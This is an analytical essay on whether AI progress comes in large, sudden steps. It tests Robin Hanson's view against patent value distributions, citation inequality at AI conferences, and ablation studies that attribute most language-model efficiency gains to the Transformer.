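Patents cite earlier patents much as papers cite earlier papers. More valuable inventions generally attract more citations, but the relationship is loose. Kogan and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg found a company's market value to be about 3% higher if its patents each had one more citation than the median. In Kogan and colleagues' own data, one more citation went with a 0.1% to 3.2% higher patent value. The lowest figure comes from comparing patents that the same company received in the same year, and it may be so low partly because the share-price method can hardly distinguish between such patents.

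Other researchers have disagreed about whether a patent's value always rises with its citations. A 1999 survey of 962 patents found that one more citation went with over $1 million more in value. But a 2013 study of licensing revenue found that value rose with citations only up to a point and then fell. Kogan and colleagues give an example of a well-cited patent with little commercial value. In 2001, IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an airplane restroom. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM stopped paying the renewal fees and let it lapse.

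For Hanson, it matters more that citations are far less unequal than returns. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated tail exponents of 3 to 5 for patent citations, compared with 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. Suppose the exponents are 4 and 0.8, and citations rank inventions perfectly by value. Value would then rise with the fifth power of citations, so a patent with twice as many citations as another would be worth 32 times as much. Real citations rank inventions much less accurately, but the example shows how a modest lead in citations could correspond to a much larger lead in value.

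This evidence comes from citations between patents, and citations between papers may track value better or worse. Still, it is a reason to doubt that "not that lumpy" citations imply small advances. It also makes it harder to conclude from similar citation curves that two fields are equally lumpy.

### Differences between technologies

In a 2018 note, Hanson asked whether the distributions of patent value and citations vary by topic, and whether they are more unequal in computer science, AI and machine learning.

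Vigil and Zhang compare four broad technologies. For renewal fees, they used Mark Schankerman's 1998 estimates for French patents from 1969 to 1982, and filled in the distribution by assuming a lognormal. For share prices, they used an updated version of Kogan and colleagues' data, which runs to 2019. They also counted citations to US patents granted between 1976 and 2006, and adjusted them for each patent's age and field. The top 10% of patents held these shares:

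| Technology | Renewal fees | Share prices | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Chemicals | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| Mechanical | 76% | 52% | 35% |
| Electronics | 80–86% | 60% | 42% |

Patent values seem to be more unequal in some technologies than in others, but the ranking depends on the method. Mechanical patents are much more unequal than pharmaceutical ones by renewal fees, but the least unequal of the four technologies by share prices and by citations. Electronics patents are far more unequal than pharmaceutical ones by renewal fees, slightly more by share prices and slightly less by citations. Another renewal study, of European patents applied for from 1980 to 1985, found almost no difference between pharmaceuticals and electronics, with the top 10% of patents holding about 85% of the value in pharmaceuticals and 86% in electronics.

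Lognormals fitted to the French data imply that the top 1% of patents hold about 18% of the value in pharmaceuticals and between 42% and 52% in electronics. Citations don't show this gap, so if the French estimates are right, a test based on citations would miss a big difference in lumpiness between the two technologies.

None of the four groups is computing or AI, though electronics is close, so the comparison does not answer Hanson's question. Vigil and Zhang also found that value distributions in narrower classes within electrical technology closely resembled the distribution for the whole. This is at most weak evidence that AI patents resemble those in neighboring fields, because the test used share-price estimates, which depend heavily on company size. Classes could look alike because similar companies hold the patents, even if the inventions differ.

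### The case for small improvements

No one systematically records small improvements, so most of the evidence for their importance comes from the history of particular industries. Using thirty years of detailed cost data from DuPont's rayon plants, Hollander (1965) found in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. Rayon already existed, so these gains came from making a known product more cheaply. This supports the idea that a great deal of progress follows the original invention, but the proportion includes technical changes of every size.

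Baily (1985) complained that earlier studies of innovation had emphasized only the big breakthroughs, although small improvements "can be equally important". Hanson makes the stronger claim that small improvements provide most of the value. In his interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of the best locomotives, which he said had improved fairly smoothly over time. He was speaking from memory, gave no source, and was not sure whether the measure was speed or energy efficiency.

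Still, both sides could be right. The locomotive example measures what the best machine could do, while the patent studies measure what inventions earned. Earnings could be much more unequal than improvements in performance for several reasons.

Many improvements are never patented. An engineer who finds a slightly better temperature for a chemical process may have nothing to patent, or may prefer to keep it secret. Suppose patented inventions provide half of the value of all innovation, and unpatented improvements, all of them small, provide the other half. If the top 10% of patents hold 88% of the value of patented inventions, as in the German survey, they hold only 44% of the value of all innovation, and Hanson's claim would be true. If patented inventions instead provide 80% of the value of all innovation, the top 10% of patents hold 70% of it, and his claim would be false. We can't determine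 from patent data which split is closer to the truth.

A patent's value to its owner also differs from its effect on performance. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor scientific advance can earn a lot by keeping competitors out. Value also depends on the size of the market. If one invention cuts the fuel use of ten million cars by 2%, and another does the same for ten thousand tractors that each use about as much fuel as a car, the first may be worth a thousand times as much, even though the technical step is the same size.

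Simulations by Scherer and colleagues suggest that such differences in opportunity explain much of the inequality in profits. They started from research by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students on projects in 16 companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues then simulated 156 firms that had different chances of success at each stage but the same potential profit. The top 10% took only 24% of the profits, far less than in any of the real samples. From more detailed simulations, they concluded that potential profits must also be very unequal. A project's potential profit depends on the size of its market as well as the quality of the invention, so technical advances need not be as unequal as potential profits.

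The value of a large invention also includes the value of later improvements to it. Baily's example is the shuttleless loom, a breakthrough that was available by the 1970s but could not yet be used throughout the textile industry. If engineers later adapt such a loom to more kinds of cloth, the original patent becomes more valuable, and the gain is counted as part of the original invention's value in a study of patents. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the improvements would be worthless without the loom, which would itself be worth much less without them.

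The listed companies show that a company can gradually become worth vastly more than its peers without one enormous leap. Scherer and colleagues fitted a power law to the share values of 53 companies that survived until 1995, this time including Microsoft. The exponent fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 at the end of 1995, so the values became much more unequal. The companies' monthly price changes looked mostly random, and multiplying many random percentage changes together produces a lognormal distribution. Share prices also respond to sales, competition and investors' moods, so these changes are not a record of innovations.

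Hanson's argument depends more on the lead an invention gives a team at the start than on what it has earned twenty years later. An invention may eventually be worth a hundred times the average because other people spent those years improving it and finding uses for it. In that case, its inventors would have had only a modest advantage while only they knew how to make it.

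## Can citation counts show whether machine learning advances in larger steps than other fields?

Hanson's test is whether citations are more unequal in machine learning than in other fields. In his 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that relative citation counts would not vary much more in machine learning than in most fields through history. He did not say how to measure that variation, or how much greater it would have to be to change his mind.

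Nobody appears to have tested this. The closest published counts suggest that citations are unusually unequal in machine learning, but their methods differ too much from those used for other fields to establish it. Even a careful comparison would be weaker evidence than Hanson hoped, because two fields can have the same citation curve even if their advances differ greatly in size.

### Rank and size

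Suppose two fields each make 100 advances that add up to 100 units of progress. In the first field, each advance is worth between 0.95 and 1.05 units. In the second, one advance is worth 90 units and the others about 0.1 each. Suppose also that in both fields the best advance gets 1,000 citations, the second best gets 500, the third best gets 333, and so on down to 10 for the hundredth. The two citation curves are identical, and the best advance has 19% of the citations in each field. But the best advance supplied about 1% of the progress in the first field and 90% in the second.

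Hanson added to his post the objection that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. This could happen because researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with the best existing one, which they will cite whether it beats the runner-up by 1% or by a factor of ten.

The objection affects how much we should learn from an ordinary-looking curve. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Here, the odds that machine learning is unusually lumpy change as follows:

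odds after = odds before × P(ordinary curve | lumpy) / P(ordinary curve | not lumpy)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 20% chance that machine learning is unusually lumpy. If citations follow size, a lumpy field might have an ordinary curve 10% of the time, and a normal field 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9, so an ordinary curve lowers the chance from 20% to about 3%. If citations follow rank, both kinds of field have an ordinary curve 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. Someone who considers the two rules equally likely should end up at about 12%. The less confident we are that citations follow size, the less an ordinary curve should lower our estimate.

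Hanson replied that a pure rank rule would be surprising, and that he would want clear evidence that fields differ greatly in how lumpy their advances are before accepting it. He is probably right that the pure rule is false. If every field followed it, all the citation curves would match, but the top 1% of papers seem to receive more than twice as large a share of citations in software engineering as in agronomy.

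But similar curves are also surprising if citation counts reflect the size of advances. Many factors multiplied together could explain why the sizes are roughly lognormal in every field, but not why mathematics, nuclear physics and cybernetics have almost the same spread. It is at least as plausible that researchers in every field have similar citing habits.

If citations don't reflect differences in lumpiness between fields, it is also hard to use them to provide the evidence Hanson asks for. French renewal fees suggested a large difference in lumpiness between electronics and pharmaceutical patents that patent citations did not show. Hanson came close to granting this objection in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, when he allowed that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense" and still look the same once translated into citations.

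The test would fail if most of the variation in citations had nothing to do with the size of the advance, even if size had some effect. If citations rose with the square root of size in every field, the comparison would still work, because a lumpier field would have more unequal citations. But suppose size accounts for only 0.1 of the usual sigma squared of 1.3, and luck, fame and fashion account for the rest. A field whose advances had twice the usual spread on the log scale would then have a sigma squared of 1.6, which is within the range of 1.0 to 1.8 that Radicchi and colleagues found among ordinary fields. If size instead accounted for half of the 1.3, the same field would have a sigma squared of about 3.3, far outside that range, and its top 1% of papers would receive 30% of its citations instead of 12%.

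### Why the curves look alike

Part of the variation comes from cumulative advantage, the tendency of papers to attract citations because they already have many. Researchers find papers through reference lists, so if one paper has ten citations after a year and an equally good one has five, readers will come across the first about twice as often, and its lead may grow. The *Science* article that Hanson relied on describes a model that combines this tendency with the decline in new citations as papers age and each paper's "fitness", or appeal to other scientists.

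Golosovsky used a model of this kind to explain why different fields have similar citation curves. He followed 40,195 physics papers, 6,313 mathematics papers and 3,043 economics papers from 1984. His model separates direct citations, by authors who found the paper through a search, a journal or a colleague, from indirect ones, by authors who found it in another paper's references. Each direct citation can set off a chain of indirect ones. For most papers, the total after t years is approximately:

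K(t) = η × R₀ × B(t)

Here η is the paper's fitness, R₀ is the average number of references per paper in the field, and B(t) is a factor that is the same for all papers in the same field and year. Dividing by the field's average citation count cancels R₀ and B(t), so a paper's relative citation count equals its fitness divided by the average fitness. Golosovsky estimated that fitness was roughly lognormal in physics (sigma 1.13), economics (1.10) and mathematics (1.08). The squares of these sigmas are about 1.2 to 1.3, close to the value that Radicchi and colleagues found for their shared curve.

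This supports Hanson less than it first seems to, because fitness is not the same as the size of an advance. Cumulative advantage cancels out for most papers, leaving fitness, which each paper has from the start. But Golosovsky defines fitness by a paper's appeal to readers, and the attributes he lists as fixed at publication include the journal, the institution, the authors' reputation and the paper's length. He also inferred fitness from citations, so it cannot serve as an independent check on them.

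Golosovsky's explanation for the similar fitness curves is a more serious problem for the test. He thinks they probably arise because research teams and institutions have the same kind of hierarchy in every field, and because editors in different fields reject weak papers at about the same level. If so, the shared curve reflects how scientists organize their work. Machine-learning researchers also work in teams, compete for prestige and submit to reviewers, so their papers might produce the usual curve however large their best advances are. Golosovsky offers this explanation tentatively and did not test it.

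There is better evidence that prestige affects citations. *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations* (2018) examined 42 million papers published between 1996 and 2016 and concluded that a journal's reputation has a substantial long-term effect on how many citations its papers get. Yearly citations roughly followed a lognormal distribution before adjusting for the journal, and a power law with a cut-off afterwards. Good journals also select good papers, so adjusting for the journal may remove some real differences in quality as well as the effect of prestige.

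Waltman and colleagues suggest an interpretation that suits Hanson better. They write that fields may have different curves simply because impact is more unequal in some fields, with a few highly influential papers and many minor ones, and they warn against correcting for such differences. Hanson's test relies on this explanation, but they offer it as a possibility and had no separate measure of impact to confirm it.

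Cumulative advantage could also make machine learning look lumpier than it is. In Golosovsky's model, the chance of an indirect citation rises slowly as a paper collects citations, which makes the tail of the distribution heavier. This effect was stronger in fields with longer reference lists, although he compared only three fields. A field with long reference lists could therefore have an unusually heavy tail without unusually large advances. Counting only early citations would reduce the problem, because most of them are direct, but fields look less alike over short periods for other reasons. An unusual distribution for machine learning would therefore be evidence against Hanson, but it wouldn't prove him wrong.

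### Research that nobody publishes

In the comments on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, one reader suggested that the curves are so consistent because nearly all citations come from the same kind of institution, the university. This resembles Golosovsky's explanation. The reader expected the lumpiest marketing research to be kept secret inside companies like Amazon and Google, and gave algorithmic trading as another field that hides its best work. A second reader argued that almost no progress in computer science happens at universities, and that a company with a big discovery would not want to alert its competitors.

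The claim about universities is exaggerated, at least for AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the most-cited papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The paper on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete so that one learns to produce realistic images, had a first author at the University of Montreal. The latent diffusion paper, which introduced a way to generate images with less computation, had a first author at a university in Munich.

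Hanson answered the secrecy objection by arguing that people who call recent progress in machine learning rapid or lumpy point to published results, so there must be enough published results to test. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, who had cited AlphaGo Zero. Companies also published the two most famous designs of the period, deep residual networks (Microsoft) and the Transformer (Google).

It is a weaker answer to someone who worries about what companies will do with a larger discovery. Suppose citations perfectly track the size of each advance, and machine learning has a sigma squared of 3, so that the top 1% of papers would receive 28% of citations if researchers published everything. If companies kept exactly those papers secret, the top 1% of the remaining papers would receive about 13%, almost the same as the 12% in an ordinary field that published everything. Companies are unlikely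 to hide every such paper, but they have the most reason to hide the advances that would put them furthest ahead, which are the ones that matter for a local takeoff.

### Counts from AI conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven leading AI and language-processing conferences between 2014 and 2024, with about 6.6 million citations. It measures citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has nearly all of them.

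The coefficients for individual conferences were generally between 0.6 and 0.8. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was often among the most unequal. Over the decade, inequality at most conferences was lowest around 2019 to 2021 and then increased again.

By comparison, a lognormal with the usual sigma squared of 1.3 has a Gini coefficient of 0.58, and the coefficients for the fields that Radicchi and colleagues studied would range from about 0.52 to 0.66. So citations look more unequal at the conferences than in ordinary fields. A lognormal with a coefficient of 0.8 would give the top 1% of papers about 30% of citations.

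However, Ma and colleagues based their coefficients on citations counted year by year, while Radicchi and colleagues counted citations over about a decade and left out uncited papers. Many papers have no citations yet when only a single year is counted, including nearly half of those at IJCAI, a broad AI conference, in 2024. If half the papers have no citations and the rest follow the usual curve, the coefficient rises from 0.58 to 0.79. A short counting period could therefore produce most of the apparent difference.

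The total citations that papers had collected by October 2025 avoid this problem but have another. In a lognormal with a sigma squared of 1.3, the average is 1.9 times the median. At four of the conferences, it was between 3 and 7 times the median:

| Conference | Papers, 2014–2024 | Average citations | Median citations | Average ÷ median | Papers with at least 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
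| ICLR (machine learning) | 7,691 | 230 | 35 | 6.6 | 2.9% |
| NAACL (language) | 2,540 | 163 | 26 | 6.3 | 0.75% |
| EMNLP (language) | 7,106 | 81 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.73% |
| ACL (language) | 4,965 | 98 | 32 | 3.1 | 1.1% |

These figures combine papers that had a decade to collect citations with papers that had less than two years, which widens the spread of citation counts. We can't tell from the totals how much of that spread would remain among papers published in the same year.

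The evidence from very highly cited papers is also mixed. At NeurIPS, 283 of 18,701 papers had at least 1,000 citations, compared with about 160 expected from a lognormal distribution with the same average and a sigma squared of 1.3. At ICLR, about 226 papers did, slightly fewer than the 243 expected from the same calculation. NAACL's average is much higher than ACL's and EMNLP's, but its median lies between theirs, and its share of papers above 1,000 citations is no higher than EMNLP's. A few papers with extremely high citation counts probably raise its average. NAACL published the paper introducing Google's language model BERT, the most cited language-processing paper in the list by Li and colleagues.

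### Computer science as a whole

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each year's citations were divided among the papers that received any. It was about 0.60 until 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If the counts were lognormal, the share of a year's citations going to the top 1% of cited papers would have risen from about 13% to 19% at the peak.

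This is the best sign so far that something changed when machine learning began to advance quickly. AI's share of computer-science papers also grew, from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. But Lu and colleagues had incomplete citation data before 2012, so they can't say whether AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom that year, had a similar effect.

The rise also doesn't show that advances became larger. Lu and colleagues treat it as a sign that researchers were crowding into the same topics, and they have other evidence for this. Authors changed subfield 918,862 times, with 54% of the moves into AI, and the keywords in papers' abstracts became more concentrated after 2017. When thousands of newcomers start working on language models, they all cite the same few foundational papers, so citations become more unequal even if those papers are no larger advances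 than earlier ones. But the newcomers may have come because the Transformer was an unusually large advance, which would also fit the citation counts.

Lu and colleagues did not calculate the same coefficient for other fields, so we don't know whether citations became more unequal there too. Their figures cover systems and theory research as well as AI, and combine papers of all ages.

Citations in computer science had a heavy tail well before the Transformer. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.8 to the most-cited 4% of journal articles in its sample, which matches the exponent Brzezinski later found for the field. The most-cited conference paper had 2,707 citations, compared with 1,014 for the most-cited journal article. A wide spread in machine learning citations today might therefore be a long-standing feature of computer science, or of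 conferences, and have little to do with recent breakthroughs.

### The most-cited papers of the century

The most-cited papers provide what looks like the strongest evidence for lumpiness. A 2016 Microsoft paper on deep residual networks came first in *Nature*'s ranking of the most-cited papers published since 2000, according to Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*. These networks have shortcuts that carry information past some of their layers, which makes it practical to train much deeper networks. The paper had between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database. Four of the top ten papers were about AI. The Transformer paper came seventh, according to the University of Toronto.

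The residual-networks paper is still gaining citations quickly. Papers published in 2023 cited it between 19,826 and 33,339 times, more than any other work, according to a *Nature* feature.

Even so, the residual-networks paper has only a small share of its field's citations. The 60,406 papers that Ma and colleagues collected from seven conferences have about 6.6 million citations in total. The residual-networks paper, which appeared at a different conference, has between 1.6% and 3.9% as many. Its share of all citations to machine-learning papers must be smaller, because the seven conferences publish only part of the field's work. Its citation count is so large partly because AI researchers now publish and cite so much.

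The ranking also shows how poorly citations can measure the size of an advance. It mostly contains methods and software, and leaves out gravitational waves, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A 2015 review of deep learning came 16th, although reviews only summarize earlier advances. The second most-cited work in 2023 was a compilation of cancer statistics. In the list by Li and colleagues, PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, has 7,370 citations, more than most of the scientific results around it. Researchers cite such works because they use them, and a convenient tool can attract more citations than a deeper discovery.

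Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the 2015 review, told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage in citations because many other fields draw on AI research. A hospital team that uses a residual network to read X-rays will cite the Microsoft paper, but rarely has a reason to cite a result in pure mathematics. Wide use may be a kind of importance, and an insight that improved every mental task would presumably be widely useful. But a method can be useful in many fields and still give its inventors only a small lead over other AI teams.

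### How to run the test

A fair version of Hanson's test is easier to run now than in 2018, when papers from the previous five years had not had time to collect many citations. Papers from 2013 to 2017 have now had at least eight years to do so. We could count each paper's citations over its first eight years, compare it only with papers from the same year, and do the same for every large field of science.

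The database used for this comparison has to include conference papers and preprints, and treat different versions of a paper as one. Li and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open database, and warn that it may undercount citations to famous papers because it lists versions separately. In their data, the Transformer paper has only 21,210 citations, and the residual-networks paper is missing from the five most-cited papers in computer vision, although it appeared at one of the field's main conferences. Errors like these remove citations from the highly cited papers that matter most to this comparison. *Scientometric engineering* (2021) built a citation network from arXiv, a preprint server used by researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and a similar network could make comparisons between these fields fairer.

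For the comparison itself, the share of citations held by the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers would be better than a fitted curve. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, fitted several curves to papers from 20 subjects and found that no single one was best for all of them and that the fitted parameters seemed unreliable. It would also help to:

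- compare random samples of equal size, since the top paper's share falls as a field grows;
- report results with and without uncited papers, reviews and software;
- count citations from within the field separately, so that hospitals using AI do not make AI research look lumpier;
- add up citations by team as well as by paper, because Hanson's argument is about teams.

Both sides should agree in advance on what result would count as unusual. For example, they might call machine learning exceptional if its top 1% of papers held a larger share of citations than the top 1% in 95% of other fields. They should also compare machine learning with computer science before 2012, in case citations have always been more unequal across the whole discipline.

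None of this would answer the rank objection, which requires advances whose size we can measure without citations. Machine learning has some, because researchers can test how much a new method improves a system's performance. If methods with ten times the effect consistently received, say, three times the citations, and the same held for advances in batteries or solar cells, then a lumpier field should have more unequal citations and Hanson's test would be sound. If citations hardly depended on the size of the improvement, we could learn almost nothing from an ordinary curve for machine learning, and it would make more sense to compare the improvements directly.

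## How much of the progress in language models came from one architecture?

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson proposed a way to measure advances in AI without citations. When he was an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers often presented a system's architecture in a diagram and gave it much of the credit for the results. He suspected that good systems were good mainly because people had put a lot of work into them. Researchers could test this by building systems with different architectures, varying the effort they put into each, and measuring how much architecture and effort affected the results.

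Hanson said that the whole debate was about how much a better architecture improves a system. If it makes the system 1% or 10% better, it is worth having but hardly affects when powerful AI arrives. If it makes the system 100 times better, a team that finds one could suddenly be far ahead of everyone else.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came closest to this experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with old and new designs and compared how much computation each needed. They estimate that one change of architecture produced most of the gain in training efficiency that they could account for between 2012 and 2023. But its advantage was modest in small models and grew with model size, so the results give some support to both Hanson and his critics.

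### Small changes gain little

Gundlach and colleagues measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. If an old method needs 10^18 FLOP and a new one reaches the same performance with 10^17, the gain is 10x. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text.

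They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. No single change gained as much as 2x:

| Newer component | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range | 1.87x |
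| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Set how fast the model learns at each stage | under 1.05x |

The changes also improved efficiency less in combination than the product of their individual gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once to get something like an early Transformer. Based on that product, the modern version should have been 3.55x more efficient than this one, but it was only 1.33x more efficient. Compared with the older architecture they used as a baseline, the modern Transformer should have been 21.7x more efficient but was 7.9x more efficient.

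They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer fit the engine, and a mechanic would then overestimate how much of a century's progress came from engines. But the size of the discrepancy depends partly on the method. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together produced a 2.7x gain, much closer to the prediction.

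An earlier study estimated that language models became about 22,000x more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76x at the scale of their ablations, even after adding generous estimates from other research for three changes they had not tested.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some advances help more at larger scales. They compared Transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a standard design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes a passage one word or word fragment at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once.

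The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The team trained both on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, so a small version of Hanson's test takes little compute.

No model can predict text perfectly, so the team subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remainder:

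loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and a larger exponent α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Reversing the four later changes lowered the Transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the Transformer's remaining loss and 14% of the LSTM's. The LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much compute to get the same 19% reduction. So each time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4.

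The modern Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. The fitted curves imply an advantage of about 77x at the compute developers typically used in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer. An innovation whose gain grows with compute like this is scale-dependent.

The second scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. The 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change rather than measuring it by experiment. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is right and worked out how much compute Kaplan's advice would waste.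 By their calculation, the gain is only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7x at 2023 compute levels and about 7x at 10^23 FLOP.

### Dividing up the gain

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model that year. They got 3,360x relative to the LSTM. Because the separate gains multiply, their logarithms add up, and each innovation's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total:

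| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7x | 1.31 | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6x | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations together account for 88%. The 2.6x for smaller changes includes 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x figure from other research.

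Without logarithms, each change's share of the total gain would depend on the order in which we count the changes. The Transformer would account for about 10% of the gain if we counted it first, raising efficiency from 1x to 352x, but nearly all of it if we counted it last, raising efficiency from about 10x to 3,360x. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, and they suit a field in which each advance multiplies what a given budget can achieve.

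The amount of compute changes the total gain much more than it changes the Transformer's share of that gain. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer's advantage was 7.9x. The four later changes explain 1.33x of it, which leaves about 5.9x for the original Transformer. If we include the same 2x for mixture-of-experts, the Transformer's share of the total is about 65%, not much lower than at 2023 compute. But the total gain is only about 16x, compared with 3,360x at 2023 compute. A share like 72% therefore measures how concentrated progress was, but not how far ahead the best advance could put a team.

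### What this means for the size of a lead

The result seems to count against Hanson's view. He said a factor like 10 or 100 would make a sudden lead possible, and 77x is near the top of that range. One invention also accounted for 72% of the logarithmic gain, a higher concentration than anything in the patent data, where the most valuable tenth of inventions earned most of the money. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

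Hanson could reply that much of the gain arrived gradually. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew 4.1x a year. If we extend that trend back to 2012, a team that had invented the Transformer that year would have gained less than 10x from it. The estimated gain kept growing after the Transformer was invented, from 77x in 2017 to 352x in 2023.

This reply is only partly convincing because, by these estimates, anyone who switched to the Transformer in 2017 could have had 77x of its eventual 352x gain, which is 74% on a log scale.

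We can also convert the gain into time. At 4.1x a year, compute takes about three years to grow by a factor of 77. Google published the Transformer's design, but if it had kept the design secret, and its rivals had spent the same amount on LSTMs and found nothing better, they would have needed about three years to catch up with Google's first Transformers. That is a long lead in a competitive industry, though the rivals could have shortened it by spending more.

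Hanson also didn't say what "100 times better" would mean. The fitted curves imply that, at equal compute in 2017, the LSTM's remaining loss would have been about a third higher than the Transformer's. Measured in compute, the same advance is a factor of 77. Neither figure measures how much more useful the better model would be.

Scale dependence makes one version of a local takeoff less plausible. In Hanson's 2017 description, a small team finds a great architecture and outgrows the world. But a small team that finds a scale-dependent architecture gets only a small part of its benefit until it can afford large training runs, and it may not recognize what it has found. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several such methods on small models and found that they lowered performance at first, then matched the baseline as the models grew.

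But scale dependence could also make progress more sudden when an algorithm is discovered late. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, points out that an algorithm that would improve efficiency 3x today might improve it 100x if nobody found it until compute had grown much further. If the Transformer had not been discovered until 2023, the first large laboratory to try it would have become hundreds of times more efficient all at once.

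The same article gives a reason to think such long delays are unlikely. As compute grows, a scale-dependent advance becomes easier to notice, because even a crude version outperforms a carefully tuned older system. Someone who tried a crude Transformer in 2026 might find it 100x better than an LSTM. Several teams would therefore probably find such an advance before its potential gain became enormous, provided they were trying the right kind of design.

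Small contributions also deserve more credit than the 12% in the table. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues that the main benefit of most changes to model design was to make large training runs possible. Larger models tend to become unstable in training or run out of memory, and researchers spent years removing these obstacles. Each fix may hardly change the efficiency of a small model, but developers could not have used the Transformer at 10^22 FLOP without many such fixes. This is what Hanson meant when he said that big ideas need many smaller ones to make them work.

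### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 352x figure is based on models at least a thousand times smaller than the leading models of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that discusses an earlier version of the results, criticizes those results for extending trends "heroically" across five orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM's trend might bend in that range, and nobody has trained an LSTM at 10^22 FLOP to find out.

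Small errors in the exponents also have large effects on the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in each direction. When they held the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent innovations still supplied most of the gain in every case, so the finding that progress was concentrated is much more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

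The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had one layer, which did better than two at every size the team tested, but more layers might help in much larger models. The comparison also leaves out both later improvements to LSTMs and intermediate designs, such as the LSTMs with attention that translation researchers were using before 2017. Part of the 352x may therefore have come from a series of smaller steps.

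Effort, which was half of Hanson's proposal, is a further problem. Gundlach and colleagues varied compute but not the amount of work that people put into each design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but, as the team acknowledges, very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. A fairer test would give both designs equally skilled engineers and equal time. It might show that some of the Transformer's apparent superiority comes from the work that Hanson thought explained most good systems.

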